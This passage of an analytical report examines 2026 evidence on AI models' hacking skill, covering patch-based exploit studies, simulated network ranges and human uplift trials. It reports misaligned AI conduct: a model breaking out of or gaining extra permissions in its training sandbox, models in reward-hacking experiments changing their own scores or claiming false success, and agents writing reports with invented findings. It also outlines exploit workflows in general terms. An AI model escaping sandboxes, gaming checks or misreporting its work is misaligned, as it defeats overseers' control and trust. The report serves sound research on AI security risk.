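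An Anthropic employee also objected to describing the behaviour as hacking the company. To the company's knowledge, the model never ran code on Anthropic's own systems outside the sandbox, and any extra permissions it gained applied inside its training environment. Critics replied that the permissions are part of what makes the environment a sandbox, so the model did break a deliberate barrier. The choice of term makes little difference to the question of skill, because a model can defeat a badly configured barrier without being able to defeat a well-built one.

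Anthropic's examples do not closely match the skill in which the Mythos models stand out most. Getting to a command line or finding hidden information mainly takes curiosity about how a machine is set up, while a Firefox exploit requires corrupting the browser's memory in a precisely controlled way. Practice at tasks like Anthropic's examples might make a model more persistent and more likely to look for weaknesses, but it is unlikely to teach the model much about memory corruption.

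This explanation doesn't easily account for the low rate of bypasses. Internet access would help with many training tasks, and Anthropic notes that bypasses were rare even where they could have worked. If training had doubled the odds of a bypass in each round, a rate of 0.01% would have passed 50% after 14 rounds. Something must have held the rate down, whether better sandboxes, penalties or a shortage of opportunities. An average for the whole run also doesn't show whether the rate changed. A rising rate would suggest that the model was learning to break out, while a falling rate would suggest that later training had replaced the habit.

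The later Claude models provide more evidence, though it is weak. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Mythos 5, the most notable finding was unreadable reasoning in a few environments, not escapes to the internet. Yet Mythos 5 produced full Firefox exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. If escapes had become rarer, something else must have caused that improvement. But Anthropic did not publish an escape rate for Mythos 5, so escapes may have been as common as before and no longer surprising.

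The other piece of evidence is that Opus 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, yet is much worse at writing exploits. If breaking rules were the main source of hacking skill, one would expect the two models to be closer in skill. The commentator replied that these figures come from staff using finished models, and that developers may train the habit out of a model towards the end, so a model can break many rules in training and few afterwards. The commentator also assumed that Opus 5 trained on less data overall, which would have given it less practice even if the same share of both models' training tasks allowed rule-breaking. They conceded that it is hard to trace these abilities to any one part of training, but still thought that breaking rules in training had probably helped.

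The reply is fair about the limits of the monitoring figures, but it relies on amounts of training that Anthropic keeps private, which makes the explanation very hard for outsiders to test. Bypasses may well have made Mythos Preview more willing to test its limits, but there is no good evidence yet that they account for much of its skill at writing exploits.

### Training an open model on security tasks

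Researchers who work with open models can start from the same model and change only what it practises. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on security tasks built from publicly recorded flaws. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in open-source software. The model receives the program's source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it.

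A program can check CyberGym answers without human help. The model's input must crash the version of the software that contains the flaw but not the repaired version. An input that crashes both has triggered some other problem and does not count. CyberGym does not require the model to take control of the software, so it tests an earlier stage of an attack than the Firefox exploits do.

| Model | Parameters | CyberGym tasks solved in one attempt |
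|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 after CyberFactory training | 397 billion | 58.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |

The training added 28.5 points. The model stayed the same size, so size cannot explain the gain, and every model in the comparison used the same tools and had one hour per task. This is far better evidence for the effect of security training than any comparison between commercial models.

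The researchers trained Qwen to imitate a teacher model, GLM 5.2, rather than using reinforcement learning. GLM 5.2 attempted the training tasks with a written procedure for analysing flaws, and the researchers kept its successful attempts as training examples. After training, Qwen followed the procedure without being shown it. In the recorded test attempts, it compiled programs with a tool for detecting memory errors 1,795 times, up from 155 before training. It also guessed less often, submitting five or more answers in 2.0% of attempts, down from 10.4%.

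These changes suggest that Qwen learned a sound working method, most of which it may already have been able to carry out. The written procedure similarly helped the teacher, GLM 5.2, which solved 46.5% of tasks in 15 minutes with it, slightly more than in an hour without it. A developer might therefore quickly improve a model's security scores by teaching it to work systematically, without teaching it much about security.

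The experiment also lacks a version of Qwen trained on an equal amount of ordinary programming. Some of the 28.5 points may come from better tool use or handling of long tasks, which programming practice could also have taught. Familiarity with similar flaws may have helped too, because some of the training tasks came from collections of flaws in open-source projects, much like the material in CyberGym.

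Much of the gain from CyberFactory's security training might be possible without it. Kimi K2.7, which did not have that training, scored 22.1 points more than the original Qwen. This difference between two general-purpose models is nearly as large as the effect of the security training. It does not establish that coding skill was responsible, because Kimi is larger and its developer may have included security tasks of its own. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of how a model acquired its skill.

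### How far security training carries over

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the skill transfers. It used reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small enough to run on a home computer. The model has to turn an ordinary user account on a Linux machine into full administrator control, known as privilege escalation. Compared with a browser exploit, this task is much closer to what Mythos Preview did when it gained extra access in its sandboxes.

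The researchers first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning. They tested each version ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with a limit of 20 rounds of interaction. Imitation raised the success rate from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 93.3%.

The researchers had kept the exact programs, passwords and file locations of the test scenarios out of the training data, but ten scenarios belonged to families of weakness that the model had practised on. The final model succeeded in 93.3% of 120 runs, and all eight failures occurred in the one family that the researchers had withheld entirely, where it succeeded in only two of ten attempts. Another scenario had no direct counterpart in training, and the model solved it every time, but it was a simple one in which the machine already allowed the user to do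 anything.

The skill therefore carried over well to new examples of familiar weaknesses but poorly to an unfamiliar one. This counts against the idea that learning a few repeated tricks for escaping a sandbox would make a model good at hacking in general. The evidence is weak, though, because the test withheld only one family of weaknesses and used one very small model. Larger models usually apply what they learn more broadly, and Mythos Preview is certainly far larger.

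Claude Opus 4.7 solved every run, including those from the withheld family, without this training. It may have had other security training, and it may have read about such weaknesses, which are standard material in security courses. Still, its result shows that a strong general model does not need specialised training on these scenarios. Such training lets a small model succeed quickly and cheaply. With a limit of five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 66.7%, and Normann and colleagues estimate that each of the small model's successes cost about one eighty-third as much as one of Opus 4.7's.

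### Do models discover exploits without being asked?

Models can learn hacking from their own rule-breaking only if they first break rules unprompted. Two groups of researchers tried to produce this behaviour and got quite different results.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments by a team led by Pin-Yu Chen, who presented them at a machine learning conference in July 2026. The team trained several kinds of language model in four games, each with a loophole. In one, the model graded its own answers and was seldom audited. In another, it submitted code in a file that also contained its score, which it could change. In almost every case, the models learned to exploit the loophole without being told to cheat. A model that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or found them sooner, and training a new model to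 imitate a cheating one made the new model cheat more.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found it much harder to get models to cheat. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless they were told to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating rose only about a fifth as fast as the reward, and even this overstated the cheating because the measure also counted genuine attempts that were wrong but passed a weak test.

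The results are compatible because some loopholes were much harder to find than others. A model that grades itself will sometimes claim a wrong answer is right, and it is rewarded the first time it does. Many of the flaws in EleutherAI's problems required the model to notice a hint in the problem description and work out what it implied about the checking program. Training can't reinforce this behavior if the model never does it by chance. Rule-breaking is therefore likely to arise where the opportunity is obvious or the model is capable enough to find it by chance, which fits its appearance in models as strong as Mythos Preview.

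EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the researchers asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, although each also gained some ability at one kind it had not managed before.

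This is the best direct evidence that the ability to hack and the eagerness to do it can vary independently. It also shows why IBM's finding about transfer does not settle where hacking skill comes from. A model needs no knowledge of security to change its own score or claim success after a failure, so IBM's finding may mainly reflect a readiness to look for loopholes that carried over from task to task.

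### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies compares all three explanations, but a single experiment could. Researchers would take one model and train three copies on an equal number of attempts:

| Copy | Training tasks | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | Ordinary programming | Sealed |
| Leaky sandbox | The same programming tasks | Contains weaknesses, and answers obtained through them earn the full reward |
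| Security | Mostly the same programming tasks, with some replaced by security tasks | Sealed |

They would then test the original model and all three copies on security tasks that none of them had trained on. If general coding skill is the main cause, the coding-only copy should do much better than the original, and the other two copies should do little better than the coding-only one. If sandbox-breaking teaches hacking, the leaky-sandbox copy should beat the coding-only copy. If security training matters most, the security copy should do much better than both other copies.

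Each copy would need tests of ability, in which it is told outright to write an exploit, and tests of eagerness, in which it is given an ordinary programming job with a weakness it could exploit. EleutherAI's results suggest that a leaky sandbox might well raise eagerness without changing ability. The security tasks should include binaries as well as source code, because SRE-Bench showed that, for some models, success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

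The test would need many separate flaws and several training runs of each copy, because attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, and two runs with identical settings can turn out differently. With 250 attempts per copy, a difference between 52% and 62% is about 2.3 times its standard error. That would normally count as a real difference, but the calculation assumes independent attempts and ignores variation between runs. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether size changes the answer, which the Claude comparison cannot do.

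Anthropic could get partial evidence much more cheaply by testing the exploit skill of saved versions of Mythos Preview from different points in training, and publishing how often the model broke rules in each period. If the model became good at exploits before it began escaping its sandboxes, the escapes could not have caused that skill. If skill and escapes increased together, the question would remain open, because a model that is becoming more capable would probably get better at both.

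## Tests on real software

Companies usually publish the fix for a flaw well before all their customers have installed it. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap, and a flaw that is still unpatched on some machines an N-day. For closed-source software, the fix is a binary, and anyone who can read it learns what was wrong with the old version. N-days therefore test fairly directly whether skill at reverse engineering can produce attacks on software that people use.

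### What a patch gives away

When a company patches a closed-source program, most functions in the new binary are unchanged, and a comparison tool can list the ones that differ. Suppose the old version copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, and the new version first rejects names longer than 64 bytes. An analyst who sees the added check knows that the old version will accept a name that doesn't fit. Comparing the versions lets the analyst start with the few functions that changed instead of searching through what might be thousands, although updates often include unrelated changes too. The analyst still has to work out how to reach the faulty code and whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

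Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that this work used to be slow and specialised, which gave defenders time to install updates. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit, and the WannaCry worm, which struck 59 days after Microsoft issued a patch in 2017. WannaCry is a poor example because its makers used an exploit that existed before the patch and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Mandiant's figures also mean that nine of the 25 took less than a month, so the patch gap was dangerous before language models could read a patch.

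Companies often have good reasons to delay installing a patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* explains that IT teams often need to test patches to avoid system crashes, and that many fixes require downtime.

### Twenty-one Windows patches

A model's training data may include instructions for exploiting an old flaw. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit Linux flaws from earlier years, it referred in a few cases to other people's published walkthroughs. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study.

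All 21 flaws were in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each could allow privilege escalation, which the team chose because a program can confirm the result by checking which Windows account is in use. To exploit these flaws, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

For each flaw, the model received what any outsider could have had on the day of the patch:

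- the binary before and after the patch;
- Microsoft's public debug symbols, which match function names to addresses;
- a decompiled version of the old binary, made with Ghidra;
- a function-by-function comparison of the two versions;
- Microsoft's advisory, a short notice that gives the type of flaw and its severity.

The model worked on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025, with an ordinary user's privileges and no network access. It could write a program, run it and check whether the kernel had crashed. The researchers had set the machine to crash immediately on memory errors, which made them easy to notice.

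The researchers graded each attempt by recompiling the model's program and running it as an ordinary user on a fresh machine. A blue screen counted as a crash. An exploit counted only if it gave the user the system's highest privileges. A language model then read the code and ran it again to rule out cheating and successes that came from some other flaw.

Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, all 18 came within six hours, and usage fees totaled about $2,200. A crash proves that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it, but most attackers want control. Mythos Preview gained full control through eight of the flaws for $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, and Axios reports that the slowest of these exploits took about 5.7 hours. Preparing the decompiled code and the comparisons took about two more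 hours for all the files combined.

An attacker who needs an exploit for one particular flaw can't count on getting it for the average price of $2,000, because the model failed in all three attempts on 13 of the 21 flaws.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, but with only five of the seven that Microsoft considered more dangerous. This does not prove the ratings wrong, because they are meant to predict exploits, not crashes. But one of the eight full exploits used a flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

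### The same test with source code

Xiao and colleagues also tested the models on 18 patches to SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Because Firefox is open source, the models received the changed lines of source code instead of decompiled code, along with compiled versions from before and after each fix. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original bug report, and the test Mozilla had written for each fix. To count as an exploit, a model's code had to read a secret file that JavaScript cannot normally reach and fail on the repaired version.

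| Result | Windows (21 patches, no source code) | Firefox (18 patches, source code) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: crashes | 18 (86%) | 14 (78%) |
| Mythos Preview: full exploits | 8 (38%) | 8 (44%) |
| Opus 4.8: crashes | 15 (71%) | 11 (61%) |
| Opus 4.8: full exploits | 0 | 2 (11%) |

The lack of source code seems to have hindered Mythos Preview very little. The model triggered a larger share of the flaws in Windows, where it had to read binaries, than in Firefox. That would be unlikely if reading binaries were a serious obstacle. The comparison is rough, though, because the Windows flaws were of a different type and the model had Microsoft's advisories to help it.

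The weaker models' results are more useful for understanding how reverse engineering relates to attack. Opus 4.8 could evidently read the Windows patches, since it triggered 15 of the flaws, but it exploited none of them. In several attempts, it had most of the necessary parts but could not combine them into an exploit. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each triggered 13 of the flaws and also exploited none. Having source code did not help these models much. Sonnet 4.6 exploited one of the Firefox flaws and Opus 4.8 exploited two. Even the difference between Opus 4.8's two exploits in Firefox and none in Windows could be luck, since two successes placed at random among the 39 flaws would both land in Firefox about one time in five.

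*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern less than three weeks earlier on ExploitBench, where models receive the source-code patch for each flaw. Every model could trigger the flaws, but in the benchmark's standard software only Mythos Preview could also run code of its own choosing, which it did for 21 of 41 flaws. So the hard part for the older Claude models was writing the exploit, whether or not they had the source code. Mythos Preview could use reverse engineering to attack closed-source software because it was already good at writing exploits. A model that was good only at reverse engineering could tell an attacker what Microsoft had fixed, but the attacker would still have to write the exploit, which is most of the work.

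Writing exploits remained difficult for Mythos Preview too. ExploitGym gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview succeeded by exploiting the intended flaw within two hours on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

### How much of an attack the study covers

An exploit helps an attacker only until the flaw is patched. Xiao and colleagues compare the hours Mythos Preview needed to produce an exploit with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically and that they consider relatively fast. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and it forces a restart on day 11.

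For Firefox, the gap opens instead because Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users can install them. The median delay for the patches in the study was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, for a flaw whose fix did not reach users for another 18 days. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly every week instead of every month, which leaves attackers less time.

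Xiao and colleagues note that a real attack also involves finding vulnerable targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, which they did not test. Their Windows exploits require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. Their Firefox exploits, like the Firefox 147 exploits that Anthropic counted in April, worked only against the JavaScript engine. An attacker would need another flaw to get past the rest of the browser's protections.

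No defender was monitoring the test machines either. This matters more for using an exploit than for writing one. Attackers can practise on their own copy of Windows without crashes alerting anyone, but a single failed attempt on a victim's machine may crash it and prompt an investigation.

The models also had the function names. That is realistic for Windows, since Microsoft publishes them, but many other companies do not publish theirs. On SRE-Bench, removing the names made weaker models perform much worse but made no meaningful difference to GPT-6 Astra, so withholding them would probably hinder attackers using weaker models more than those using the best ones.

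Xiao and colleagues address the untested steps by arguing that writing the exploit has historically been the step "most bottlenecked by scarce reverse engineering expertise". If so, making exploits easier to write would help people who could already do everything else. This is plausible, because criminals who break in with stolen passwords have plenty of practice at choosing targets and staying unnoticed. But the study's evidence for the claim is weak, because it consists mainly of historical delays between patches and attacks, which include the time spent on every other step as well as on writing the exploit.

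Xiao and colleagues also go beyond their results in concluding that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, and more than half of the flaws yielded no exploit. Security researchers built the test environment, and no beginner tried to repeat the work. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview at the time, and Anthropic's public models produced no Windows exploits even with their safeguards switched off. The study's advice that companies install patches faster is better supported, because it would hold even if exploits cost several times as much.

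### Searching closed-source software for new flaws

Carlini and colleagues had already described a harder use of reverse engineering, in which Mythos Preview looked for unknown flaws in closed-source software without a patch to narrow the search. The model decompiled a stripped binary, then searched the reconstructed source code for flaws and checked them against the original binary where appropriate. The researchers repeated this many times, offline and within each company's rules for outside testers.

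They report that the model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems and wrote exploits for some. The findings included ways to take down servers remotely, flaws in phone firmware that gave full control of the device, and chains of exploits that gave an ordinary user control of a desktop computer. These would be the best available evidence that decompilation leads to new attacks, because no patch or advisory had pointed to the flaws.

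Outsiders can check very little of this. None of the companies had fixed the flaws when Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, so the researchers named no products. For two of the findings, they published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same hash, so Anthropic can later release the two documents to prove that it had them in April. Until then, readers cannot learn from the hashes what the documents contain, and the researchers note that the files could be empty. They label one as a way past a phone's lock screen and the other as a remote attack that disables an operating system.

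Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the company concerned. It did not say when it reported these two flaws, but if it did so by the day of the announcement, the deadline for both documents would be no later than 20 August 2026. In July, the post still showed only the hashes.

Anthropic maintains a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws. Anyone can look up the published flaws and read the fixes, so the general claim that Claude models find real flaws is well supported. The dashboard doesn't cover closed-source products, so claims about those still rest on Anthropic's word.

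The dashboard also partly answers an early criticism. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected in April that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative without knowing how many false alarms the model raised. Outside security firms have since reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, but these are only about a sixth of the 37,966 the models produced, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. The rate could easily be lower for closed-source programs. With source code, a researcher can confirm a flaw almost automatically by rebuilding the program with a tool that catches memory errors, which is harder to do with a finished binary.

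Schneier on Security points out that language models perform best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. This concern also applies to the Windows study because, although Windows is closed-source, people have written about its internals for decades. A model that does well on Windows may do worse on the software in a medical device or a factory, and Anthropic has not published comparable tests on such systems.

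### A newer model on current products

GPT-6 Astra has since used reverse engineering to develop a new attack on a current product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that this security company ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The model reverse engineered parts of the system software on an up-to-date phone and found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. It tested its exploit on databases belonging to its own app before using it on the target message. The flaw is far less serious than one that gives control of the phone, and Irregular is withholding the details until the manufacturer has dealt with it.

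The phone was one target in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular gives the model an objective but plants no flaws, so the model may have to discover a new one. Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
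| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently unreliable below the top level. Irregular does not say how many of the 86 successes depended on reverse engineering. Two of its three published examples involved memory-handling errors, in a database system and a browser's JavaScript engine. The database's source code is public. The scores therefore measure a growing ability to attack real products, and reverse engineering is only one part of that ability.

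### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the steps that the N-day study left out. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal. The first widely reported range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

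In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network and never reached the machinery. AISI reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

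These networks were easy targets. AISI had put weaknesses in them for the models to find, nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. By the summer, cheaper models that anyone can download were already making progress on them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, and estimated the cost of a full-length run at $46. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had by then nearly completed the simulation.

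AISI therefore spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's other run.

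*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) takes its details from AISI's technical report. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

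The models succeeded by analysing network protocols and operating system internals, forming hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in any earlier range. SRE-Bench, which GPT-6 Astra also leads, measures a similar ability to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. AISI has not published how much of the attack depended on reading binaries, so the link to reverse engineering remains an inference.

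Zero Energy had much better defences than The Last Ones, but several were missing or weaker than on a well-run network:

| Defence | State in Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Automated protection on each machine | On |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | On |
| Separate workstation for administrators | Present |
| People or AI systems responding to alerts | None |
| Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets in Windows | Off, because it worked badly in the simulation |
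| Security updates | None from September 2026 or later |
| Barrier between the outside machines and internal services | Weakened by a mistake in the router's settings |

The mistake in the router is the most important of these. It let the models make their connections seem to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it. The missing updates matter too. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so some of the weaknesses it used could in principle have been N-days that a more diligent company would have patched by then.

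All the successful runs were on the same network with the same mistake, so they show that the models can repeat the attack but are weak evidence about other networks. A real company's network is usually larger and includes cloud services, old equipment and staff who can be deceived. These differences can give an attacker more ways in but also make the network harder to navigate. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the same models might get further with better tools or a larger budget.

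Irregular's tests and Zero Energy probably measure different things, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI says that Zero Energy supports a "Critical" rating, the highest level in OpenAI's classification of cyber capability. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can do either of two things. The first is to write working exploits for unknown flaws, including the most severe kind, in many hardened real-world systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The model's failures on Irregular's hardest products count against the first condition, while Zero Energy bears on the second. A model could meet the second without the first, because a network built from sound products can still have a weakness in how they fit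 together.

Neither test shows whether the models could stay hidden. Nobody was answering alerts on Zero Energy, so a noisy attack could succeed as well as a quiet one. Irregular tested evasion in a separate set of short exercises. It was the only category in which Astra was hardly better than its predecessor, with an average success rate of 52% against 51%. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

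## Trials with people, and limits on access

The tests on Windows patches and simulated networks measured what models can do when security researchers run them. Most people who might misuse a model know far less, so the risk also depends on how much the model adds to their ability and whether they can access it. This added ability is called uplift. According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), it is usually measured with a randomised trial that compares people who have AI with people who work as they otherwise would.

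### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The study was about attackers below expert level, so its 157 participants were novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could consult leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack. The tasks involved network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws.

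AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical users. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose 78 of the participants were novices, split evenly, and about 38% of those with AI and 20% of those without it finished the easiest chain. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-point difference would run from about −2 to +38. Because the interval includes zero, the result would not be significant, but the data would fit an uplift of 36 points as well as no uplift. With these numbers, a trial would miss a true uplift of 18 points more than half the time.

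The harder chains could reveal even less, because a participant who completed half the steps with AI's help still counted as a failure. Aguirre and colleagues did find that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical users. These differences were not significant either, and they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who otherwise would not have, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate AI's effect.

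Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Someone using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### The same challenges with agents

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up with very different results, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only a little, to deal with hung processes.

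The models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted instead of advising. A chatbot can suggest a command, but the novice has to run it, notice that it failed, work out which part of the error message matters and report that back. An agent runs the command and reads the error itself, so it can try ten variations in the time a novice takes to copy out one. RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so its results cannot show which change mattered more. To find out, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

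The follow-up also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. That is reasonable given how simple their prompts were, but a beginner might not recognise a hung process or know when to restart. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target. If that run counted towards the results, its reported time and cost were too low.

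The follow-up is good evidence that the trial's findings were out of date by the time RAND published them. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", because nobody was defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how much the same models help defenders.

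### Who benefits most from help

Reverse engineering has a similar pair of studies. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model helps human analysts, and the people whom Doria and colleagues compared with AI agents came from this experiment. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two binaries, one with a model built into the decompiler and one without. The binary that came with the model was chosen at random.

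The model raised novices' rate of comprehension (points of understanding gained per unit of time) by about 98%, to the experts' level, but helped the experts little. It was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, which participants dealt with up to 2.4 times as fast. It sometimes misled people about where the vulnerabilities were, and most of the names, comments and types it recovered were unhelpful.

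Basque and colleagues concluded that models should be used to assist people. In the later study, however, the three best agents, working alone, matched top analysts. As with RAND's studies, both the models and the way of using them had changed between the two studies.

Users still have to judge an agent's results themselves. In the later study, Doria and colleagues examined 17 runs that scored zero. In 12 of them, all involving open-weight models, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a complete report with invented findings. A novice analyst could easily believe such a report. Invented findings harm an attacker less, because an attack based on them usually just fails and the attacker can try again.

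Other evidence suggests that experts benefit more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day capture-the-flag competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned agents, so the less-skilled teams that used them may have been weaker from the start. The data come from Hack The Box, which organised the competition. Basque and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because they assigned help at random, though their study concerns understanding a program rather than attacking one.

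### Measuring models against professionals' time

Trials with people take months, and models improve in the meantime. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a quicker method that measures models against the time experts take to do tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises the study, which involved ten security professionals and 291 tasks. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

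The time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. In a year, it grows about 2.3-fold at the slower rate and 4.3-fold at the faster one. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had time horizons of roughly three hours when they could use two million tokens per task.

GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised to ten million tokens. Models would take about ten months to improve that much at the recent rate of progress. Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget, and those measured on a small budget understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do. If the trend has continued since February, the best models should now manage tasks of about ten hours even on the smaller budget. This is an extrapolation, but GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy gives no sign of a slowdown.

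Even a 50% success rate can be useful to an attacker who can practise unnoticed, because they can try again after a failure. But the measure does not cover whether a beginner could choose a target or use the result.

### Why Opus 5 searches source code but not binaries

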